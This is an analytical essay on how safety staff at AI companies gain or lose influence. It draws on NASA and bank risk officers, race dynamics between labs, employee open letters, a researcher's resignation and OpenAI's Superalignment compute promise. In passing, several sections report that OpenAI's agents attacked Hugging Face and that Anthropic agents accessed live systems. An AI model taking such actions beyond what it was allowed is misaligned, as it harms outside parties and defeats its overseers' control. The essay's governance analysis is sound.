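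The investigators therefore recommended an independent engineering authority. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, oversee requests for waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA's safety office would get its own funding and direct authority over shuttle safety. This is very close to what supporters of formal authority want for AI companies. But the investigators didn't think the new structure would be enough. They also called for a change of culture, which they thought good leadership could bring about.

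PBS (2003) reported that NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, said the agency would fully comply, and NASA later gave its chief engineer independent authority over technical requirements. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had dealt with another foam hazard. O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin, listened to their objections and decided to launch. Discovery returned safely, but that is little evidence that he was right, because even a launch with a 5% chance of disaster would normally end well. Griffin could not overlook objections from people in Scolese's and O'Connor's positions, but he still made the final decision.

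### Risk officers in the banking crisis

Banks allow a broader test of this view than an accident inquiry, which studies one organisation that failed. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit hundreds of banks at once, and those banks had given their risk officers very different standing.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 large US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the assets in the US banking system. They used the banks' public filings to build an index of how strong and independent risk management was. The index reflected whether one officer was in charge of risk across the whole bank, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk. An early version combined five measures, including whether the chief risk officer sat on the executive board (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012, *Risk management, corporate governance,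 and bank performance in the financial crisis*).

Ellul and Yerramilli cared most about rare, very large losses. They measured a bank's "tail risk" as the average fall in its shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is twelve or thirteen days. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis, a smaller proportion of bad loans, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a bank also tended to have lower tail risk in the year after its score rose, so permanent differences between banks don't fully explain the pattern.

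Aebi and colleagues studied whom a bank's chief risk officer reports to. They collected data on 372 banks at the end of 2006 and followed their results from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher share returns and returns on equity than other banks. Those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other arrangements for governing risk made no clear difference.

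Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and did worse on some measures. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. This weakens the case for expecting directors to be more cautious than executives. Still, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board seem to have done better, even though boards in general did not restrain risk-taking.

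Neither study can show that powerful risk officers caused the better results. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also respect its risk officer, in which case giving the same powers to a risk officer at a reckless bank might achieve nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did. They seem to have remained willing to take risks after the crisis.

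The bias could also run the other way. Banks scored higher on the index if they had large derivatives businesses or if their chief executives' pay rewarded volatile share prices. If riskier banks hire stronger risk officers, a simple comparison will make those officers look less useful than they are. Comparing a bank with itself in other years removes any lasting difference in culture, but after a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli's further statistical tests suggest that such reactions can't explain the whole link, though they concede that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

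The banking evidence supports giving safety staff at AI companies a direct line to the board more strongly than it supports giving them a veto, which neither study measured. The losses in these studies also fell largely on the banks' own shareholders, who had good reason to value a strong risk officer once the crisis came, whereas the harm from an AI disaster might fall mainly on other people. Even at banks, a strong risk officer can be hard to justify in good years. Aebi and colleagues point out that a bank that held back during the boom might have earned less than its rivals and would have had to explain this to its investors.

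### Whether safety staff should have a veto

Many people who want safety staff to have money and access to the board would still refuse them a veto. One reason is that the chief executive and directors answer to shareholders, courts and regulators for what the company releases, and have to weigh every consideration, including the model's benefits. A veto may also lead product teams to stop looking for problems because they assume the safety officer will find them. Critics of the three lines model make a similar complaint, which Schuett quotes: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

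This objection applies more strongly to giving safety staff the whole decision than to giving them a veto. With a veto, executives would still have to approve every release and answer for it. The veto only adds a second approval, and most of the experts in the 2023 survey favoured having two people make critical decisions. There is a danger that each will rely on the other, but a company can reduce it by stating exactly what each approval means. The safety officer might certify only that the safeguards meet the written standard, and leave executives to judge whether the product is worth releasing.

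A more serious worry is that a veto-holder will be too cautious. People will blame her if a model she approved causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when she blocks a safe one. Using the earlier figures of $200 million for a harm and $50 million for a delay, she should block a release only if the chance of harm is above 25%. If she feels only a tenth of the cost of delay, she will block any release with a chance of harm above 2.5%, which is barely higher than the 2% base rate of dangerous releases.

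Honest mistakes can be expensive too. Suppose the adviser with the 10% false-alarm rate had a veto and used it every time she gave a warning. Over 1,000 releases, she would block 114, at a cost of $5.7 billion, and prevent 16 harms that would have cost $3.2 billion in total. The company and the public together would be $2.5 billion worse off than if everyone had ignored her. Her veto would break even if each harm cost about $360 million, and it would save a net $10.3 billion if each cost $1 billion. A fallible person's veto therefore makes sense for catastrophic risks but very little sense for ordinary ones, and a company could write that limit into its rules. It could also let a veto lapse after a month unless the board renewed it, so that a mistaken one would delay a release by weeks rather than years.

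The hardest objection to answer is that a veto is worth little if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it. A safety officer who expects to lose her job the first time she says no will probably use the veto once at most. The obvious reply is to let only the board appoint or dismiss her, and to give her a fixed term and a budget that management can't change. Internal auditors already have some of this protection, but Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Some research on auditors in other industries has found them teaming up with the managers they were supposed to monitor. The board's protection isn't perfect either, since OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but couldn't prevent his return as chief executive.

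A veto would still be better if it were hard to take away. It would force a chief executive to go to the directors, give reasons and leave a record, which would stop some bad releases. But the company's leaders would have written the rules protecting the safety officer, and they could usually rewrite them. Schuett didn't think the public should rely on AI companies to adopt even internal audit voluntarily. He expected that governments would eventually have to regulate the companies, and that the law might require internal auditors, as European rules already do for banks.

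## The view that inside influence needs outside pressure

Supporters of outside pressure share Schuett's doubt that AI companies will bind themselves. They think executives listen to trusted safety staff, and follow their own rules, as long as this doesn't hurt the business much. When it would, they expect executives to find a reason to discount a warning or change a rule, unless the law, the public or employees change what the company stands to gain.

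The best argument for this view comes from the earlier condition for delaying a release, *s* × *p* × *H* > *D*. A credible adviser can raise *p*, the executives' estimate of the chance of harm, but never above 100%. If the harm would cost $1 billion and the company would bear a tenth of it, the company can expect to lose at most $100 million. If a rival is about to launch and a delay would cost $500 million, a purely commercial executive would release the model even if he were certain it would cause the harm.

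A veto would stop that release, but the company's leaders could make the same calculation about the veto. If they expect to lose more money with the veto than without it, they have a financial reason to remove it or to weaken the standard it is based on. Companies have withdrawn such promises before, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

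Outside pressure changes how much a company expects to lose by releasing a model or by waiting, so it can change the decision even if the safety adviser is no more persuasive than before. In the earlier example, the company ignored a warning because it expected to lose $14 million by releasing the model and $50 million by waiting. A law that made it pay for 40% of the harm instead of 10% would make it wait. So would a rule that held back its rivals too and cut the cost of delay to $10 million.

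Some people came to this view after trying to restrain OpenAI from inside. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the company's governance failures were an argument for regulation. She and Helen Toner, another former director, had written in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". McCauley's opinion deserves attention because she had more formal authority than any safety employee is likely to get. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI.

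### Two companies in a race

Competition can lead a company to release a model even if its executives fear an AI catastrophe, as many say they do.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a powerful model and can release it now or wait a year for better safeguards. The market is worth $8 billion. They split it equally if both release now or both wait, but a company that releases alone takes $7 billion and leaves its rival $1 billion. Each early release also costs each company an average of $2 billion, because a disaster caused by either model would bring a clampdown on the whole industry. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

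| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If company B waits, company A makes $5 billion by releasing its model and $4 billion by waiting. If B releases, A breaks even by releasing and loses $1 billion by waiting. So A does better by releasing no matter what B does, and B is in the same position. Both release and make nothing, although each would have made $4 billion if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A's safety lead fully convinced the chief executive of the danger, the chief executive could still release the model.

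Shantanu Jain, who works on OpenAI's technical staff, described much the same problem in July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, he wrote that it is by default in the interest of individual companies and countries "to push the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off if they didn't.

If an enforceable rule set a fine of more than $1 billion for early release, each company would do better to wait whatever the other did, and neither would have to pay. If the regulator caught only half of early releases, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. A voluntary promise wouldn't help, because each company would still gain $1 billion by breaking it. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring what it refuses to do alone.

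But the conclusion depends on the invented figures. Releasing gains A $3 billion of the market and costs it $2 billion. If A expected its own release to cost it more than $3 billion, it would wait whatever B did. An executive who thought his model might well kill everyone, including him, would be very unlikely to release it for market share. He might still race if he thought a rival's model would be even more dangerous. Much then depends on whether his model really is safer, and credible safety staff could change his mind about that.

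The game is also a poor model if the companies face the same choice repeatedly, as they do when they release models every few months. Suppose each company waits as long as the other does, but never waits again once the other has released early. A company that releases early then gains $1 billion once and loses $4 billion in every later round. Waiting is at least as profitable if the company values each round at least a fifth as much as the one before. But this requires each company to see what the other is doing, which is hard when much of the danger arises in training and internal use.

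There may also be no later rounds. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified in the Musk trial that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage over everyone else. Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour as an expert witness. If he is right, a company that expects to reach AGI soon has little reason to protect a pattern of cooperation.

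Competition makes it harder for a company to hold back alone, but companies have sometimes done so, which the simple game doesn't predict. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals carried on.

### What staff can do together

Employees can pressure a company themselves, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. Suppose replacing one costs $5 million. If one researcher threatens to resign over the release in that example, the company's expected loss rises from $14 million to $19 million, and the company still goes ahead. If eight threaten to resign, the expected loss rises to $54 million, and the company waits.

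Each of the eight has good reason to keep quiet until she knows what the other seven will do, since a lone objector risks her job and changes nothing. Public signatures help. The most successful use of this leverage so far had little to do with safety. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he returned.

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control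 the pace of AI development.

On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed a request to the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026), and the number soon passed 1,200. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn counted 394 signers from OpenAI, possibly including people who signed later.

The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised this as a way to win signatures from people who disagreed about how large the risks were and whether it was time to act. The signers did disagree. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response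 in a crisis.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A widely held opinion becomes common knowledge when everyone knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. Establishing this may have been the letter's most useful effect for employees who had wondered whether their worries were unusual.

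Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind. The employees who signed were therefore hardly defying management. The companies' replies committed them to little. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

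One would expect this from companies in a prisoner's dilemma, whose leaders would welcome a rule that binds everybody. Large companies might also welcome a rule because smaller rivals would find it harder to follow. In either case, executives who support regulation may still refuse their own safety staff's next request for a delay.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

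According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, whose researchers carry on despite the hazards because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He didn't claim that the work was fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

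He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This made his warning more convincing, because someone who gives up money to speak is less likely to be speaking for gain. He still had shares in OpenAI, though.

His posts had more than 115 million views within about a day and eventually more than 170 million. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, SiliconANGLE reported. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that leaders of rival AI companies agreed within days that it was time to slow down. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and he and Altman promised that month to admit embedded evaluators. President Trump, however, said the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China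 dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. Earlier resignations had much less effect, including those of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI in February 2026, which Global News covered. By September, people had been reading about the Hugging Face attack for weeks, and on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem. A similar post six months earlier might have gone largely unnoticed, so safety staff can't rely on a resignation to bring public pressure when they need it.

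Critics complained that Coxon offered no evidence. Fortune (2026) noted that he named no leaders who should step down and proposed no legislation, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". This is a fair criticism of a claim about negligence, because a failure has to be described before anyone can fix it. It is a weaker criticism of his claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, because his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thought the risk from present models was low.

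Coxon's credibility came into question later that month, when the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with him as his posts spread. The firm's clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. That day, Fox News asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered, "Not at all."

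He gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. RedState, a conservative outlet hostile to his cause, argues in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) that this distinction doesn't justify his answer to Fox. That seems right if the firm was already acting for him when he answered Fox, but the email is from the day after his post, so it doesn't contradict the narrower denial. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires.

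Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that help with interviews doesn't make Coxon's warning false. The help also doesn't easily explain the size of his audience. The newsletter Obsolete argues that no manufactured campaign could get 100 million views in a day, and that the AI industry would have a much better image if one could. But people had believed Coxon partly because he seemed to be acting alone, and he could have avoided the problem by mentioning the firm. Staff who appeal to the public need credibility as much as those who appeal to executives do, and they have to earn it from strangers in a few days.

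### Whether to stay or leave

Hubinger agreed with much of what Coxon said and stayed at Anthropic. The usual argument for staying is that someone less careful will take over the work of anyone who resigns. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to an unsafe launch. If 20 of those 30 resign in protest, only 10 of the remaining 80 would object, so the share of objectors falls from 30% to 12.5%. The next protest will be smaller, and executives may find the company easier to run.

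This argument is strong for safety staff, whose departure directly weakens the work they care about. It applies less to someone like Coxon, who had spent most of his career making models more capable. If his replacement was worse at this work, Anthropic would move slightly more slowly, which he would presumably welcome.

The argument for staying also resembles the companies' argument for racing. A researcher stays because a less careful person would take her job, and her company keeps going because a less careful rival would take its place. Each choice may be right on its own, but together these choices keep the race going. Coxon responded by asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment "to call for different conditions", as Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him. Researchers can call for different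 conditions without resigning, especially if they do it together, but companies will have little reason to take their threat to leave seriously if nobody ever leaves.

People who stay also complain that public pressure can make executives withhold information from their own safety staff. Suppose each employee who sees a worrying test result has a 0.1% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is then about 39% if 500 people see the result and about 5% if 50 do. An executive who fears headlines therefore has good reason to show the result to fewer people, even if he trusts almost everyone, and those he leaves out may include some of the people best able to spot what is wrong.

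There is little public evidence that this has happened. OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers suggests the company was worried about leaks, but the researchers complained of a fear of speaking, which is a different problem. The argument also applies more to leaks than to resignations like Coxon's. He said he had revealed no company secrets and had only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

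## Whether promised compute and staff arrive

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and publicly promised it a large amount of compute. The team had some of what each of the three views recommends. One of its two leaders was a co-founder with a board seat, the promise was in writing, and senators later asked about it. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, and people familiar with its work said it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

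### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team with Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

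The promise covered a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company had four years to supply it. Many people thought it meant a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours told listeners that the project would get over 20% of the company's computational resources, and the South China Morning Post also described it as taking a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Transformer made the same mistake in 2024 when it reported Leike's complaint about compute. Leike may have encouraged this reading. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he had tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

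Suppose a company has 100 units of compute a year when it makes such a promise, and its capacity triples every year. If it spreads a fifth of the original capacity, 20 units, evenly over four years, the safety team gets 5 units a year. That is 5% of the company's compute in the first year, about 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth.

OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation. The source said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The table applies these readings, and the popular one, to the invented company. It shows the units the safety team would receive, with the team's share of that year's compute in brackets.

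| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

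The popular reading would require 40 times as much compute as the strictest one. A company that waited until the fourth year could supply all 20 units using less than three days of its capacity.

A shrinking share matters mainly because alignment researchers often want to test their ideas on the newest models, which take more compute to train and run. If one such experiment takes 1 unit of compute in the first year and that amount triples each year along with the company's capacity, 5 units are enough for five experiments in the first year, one in the second and none from the third. The team can still experiment on older models, which is enough for some questions but not for finding out whether a new model misbehaves in new ways.

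OpenAI did have a defensible reason to supply most of the compute late. Under its plan, the team would need vast amounts only after building the automated researcher, and a team of about 25 people might have struggled to use a fifth of the company's chips well in its first few months. This could explain a small budget at the start, but it doesn't explain well why the company refused the team's requests for more.

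### How the requests failed

OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. About six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that its ordinary allocation was far below the promised level. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. The sources said that other executives, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

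In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source said a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

All these sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and none of them said how much compute the team got. If OpenAI had meant to spread the 20 units in the example evenly over four years, it would have owed the team only about 4 of them after ten months. So the sources' main claim, that the team never got close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, which runs until July 2027. The refused requests are stronger evidence about how the company treated the team, because it was turning down requests for more compute from people whose total use was well below any generous reading of what it had told the public.

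Quarterly budgets are a particular problem for research that takes years. OpenAI's public promise covered four years, but someone had to secure the compute again every quarter. If a team has a 90% chance of keeping its budget at each review, and the reviews are independent, its chance of keeping the budget through all 16 reviews in four years is only about 19%. Executives could therefore support a project at nearly every review and still end up cutting it.

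Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point", Fortune (2024) reported. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

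In a joint reply, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike but put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work to make later models safe. This suggests that they refused the team compute partly because they valued its research less than Leike did, and not only because they were short of chips. They may have been right about the research, but OpenAI could have said that it had changed its mind about a public promise, and it did not.

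### The loss of a sponsor

Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. He lost that influence in November 2023, when he voted with other directors to remove Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never went back to work or to running the team. Five of the sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after November 2023.

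One source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be partly true, since refusals might have begun early and then become more common. If the other five sources are right, the budget of a team that OpenAI had presented as vital to humanity's future depended on one man's relationship with the chief executive. The sixth source's account is worse for the credibility view, because it would mean that even a co-founder on the board couldn't get what the company had promised him.

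Other things changed besides Sutskever's fall. Transformer noted that Leike was apparently among the few employees who did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return, although he did call on the board to resign. Executives may have trusted the rest of the team less after November because of where they thought its loyalties lay. The product teams' demand for chips may also have grown in the same months. One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and everyone who has described it from inside was on the losing side or close to it.

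The team was also losing people. Transformer counted eight employees known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by mid-May 2024. Only three of the ten people who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of research grants linked to Superalignment, excluding administrators and communications staff, were still at the company. Some departures weren't directly related to compute; OpenAI reportedly fired two of the team's researchers over alleged leaks. But losing staff weakens a team's case for more compute at the next review, and a shortage of compute gives researchers another reason to leave.

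### What OpenAI told the senators

In the summer of 2024, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would keep its promise. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked what steps it would take if so, and what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety if not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Because the senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could say yes without giving one.

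Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman similarly wrote on X, as quoted by NDTV, that "as we said last july", the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

This only partly matches what OpenAI had said. OpenAI announced that the compute would go towards "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and it expected many teams to contribute. In an interview that same month, AXRP's *24* (2023), Leike first said that the compute was for his team's effort, then widened this to "the effort of aligning superintelligence". So OpenAI never clearly promised all of it to the Superalignment team. But the announcement also described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, along with misuse, bias and disinformation, as existing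 work separate from the new effort. Altman's later wording would let the company count all of that work too.

Suppose the company in the earlier example was already using 5 units a year to make its chatbot safer before making its promise. Under the original wording, it must provide 20 new units over four years. Under the later wording, it can count that existing work, which uses 20 units over the same period, and keep its promise without giving safety researchers any more compute. Outsiders couldn't tell, because they can't see which projects the company has counted.

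### The Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models and find ways to limit them. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former senior employee found this particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

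Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him and gave up the post the following spring to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. By then OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put its Safety Advisory Group, whose chair serves one-year terms, in charge of decisions about it. Mądry and Candela each led the team for less than a year, which gave them little time to earn executives' trust.

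A former employee also told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised at OpenAI that "I could never really tell what we had promised". A company can lose track of a promise in this way without anyone deciding to break it. When OpenAI published its new Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that the company had quietly dropped a commitment to test versions of its models specially trained to be better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Such tests need extra training runs and staff, so dropping the commitment also saved compute and staff time.

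In July 2026, five months after Dylan Scandinaro became Head of Preparedness, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left when the company merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that it was "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public.

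An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat, which published it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

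The two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior people in existing teams now handle different dangers, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Whether this arrangement still amounts to a team depends on details that neither side has made public, such as whether the research leaders share a budget and whether anyone works full-time on combining their findings.

Combining the findings matters because risks that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. Suppose a company delays any release with more than a 10% chance of serious harm, and three specialists each find a 4% chance in their own fields. None of them has reason to object. But if the three dangers are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, so the company should delay the release. Jain could calculate this if all three gave her their figures. She would find it harder to notice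 that two dangers make each other worse, for instance if a model that is good at hacking could also get round the safeguards against biological misuse. People who work together every day are more likely to notice that.

The reorganisation also doesn't appear to have been aimed only at safety staff. ETV Bharat listed OpenAI's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer among the departures, along with Heidecke and the ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar.

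### Spreading safety staff out or keeping them together

After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of the company's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. Researchers elsewhere in a company may start to see safety as somebody else's job, and a separate team may hear about a design only after the people who made it are attached to it. This fits what Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda say about influence at Google DeepMind.

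Compute is another argument for putting safety researchers on large training teams, because they can sometimes add a measurement to a run that is going ahead anyway. The measurement might use a small fraction of the compute a separate team would need to repeat the run, and it doesn't require an executive to take chips from anyone.

But a product team with a deadline will use whoever is available. Suppose a company spreads 30 safety researchers across ten product teams, and each team borrows a third of their time to help with launches. The company has lost the equivalent of ten safety researchers, although no executive decided to cut safety and the official headcount is still 30. A separate safety team would notice if it lost ten members, and its leader could complain in public, as Leike did about compute. If OpenAI had dispersed his researchers in 2023, each of them might have had trouble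 getting chips without realising that the others did too.

Critics in 2024 worried instead that OpenAI's new structure put more power directly under Altman, The Information reported. Researchers dispersed across teams also usually report to a manager who has a product or training run to finish, and who therefore faces the same conflict as Glaese and Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan.

The best arrangement probably depends on the work. Staff who build filters and monitoring for a product should work alongside the people who build it, because their work is useless unless it fits the product. Research that no launch needs is much better protected when it has its own budget and a leader who can defend it. Risk testers need to be close enough to a model's developers to understand what they are testing, and independent enough to give those developers bad news. OpenAI's current structure could meet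 both needs if Jain controls her own budget, but the company hasn't said whether she does.

### Keeping the staff but losing the work

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, especially the risk that a few companies would control too much of the world's AI capability. Miles Brundage led the team until he resigned in October 2024. In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 it was dissolving her team, and that it also closed the Superalignment team. The report dates both closures to the end of 2024, but Superalignment had closed in May 2024.

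OpenAI let members of both teams look for other jobs in the company. Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, so she left. She told the court that the company would find it difficult to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done".

Musk's side chose her because her evidence would help it, and we can't infer much about her colleagues from her failure to find a suitable job. But her account shows why a company's count of its safety staff can be misleading. Suppose a company closes a team of 25 people who study one long-term problem. Ten of them leave, ten move to the safety of current products and five keep working on the original problem. The company can truthfully say that it fired nobody and still employs 15 of the 25 on safety, even though the number of them working on the original problem has fallen by 80%.

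Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed large amounts of compute to develop commercial products, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The lawyers' question was fair, because safety researchers use the same chips, and money from sales and investors pays for them. A less commercial OpenAI might have given its safety staff a larger share of a much smaller total. In the earlier example, 20% of 100 units is 20 units, while 2% of the 2,700 units the company has by its fourth year is 54.

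### Resources that arrived in 2026

Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during a companywide push on security, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. That is six times as many people as OpenAI's Superalignment team had when it closed, and the engineers had been working on products Anthropic could sell.

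The move is less impressive as a gain for safety staff. Paying customers want reliability and privacy anyway, and security protects the company's own secrets as well as the public. The move was also temporary. If the 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did about 37 person-years of work, while 25 researchers would do 100 in four years. The smaller total doesn't make the work less useful, because a company that urgently needs better security may be right to put that many people on it at once, but it wouldn't have helped a researcher with a five-year problem.

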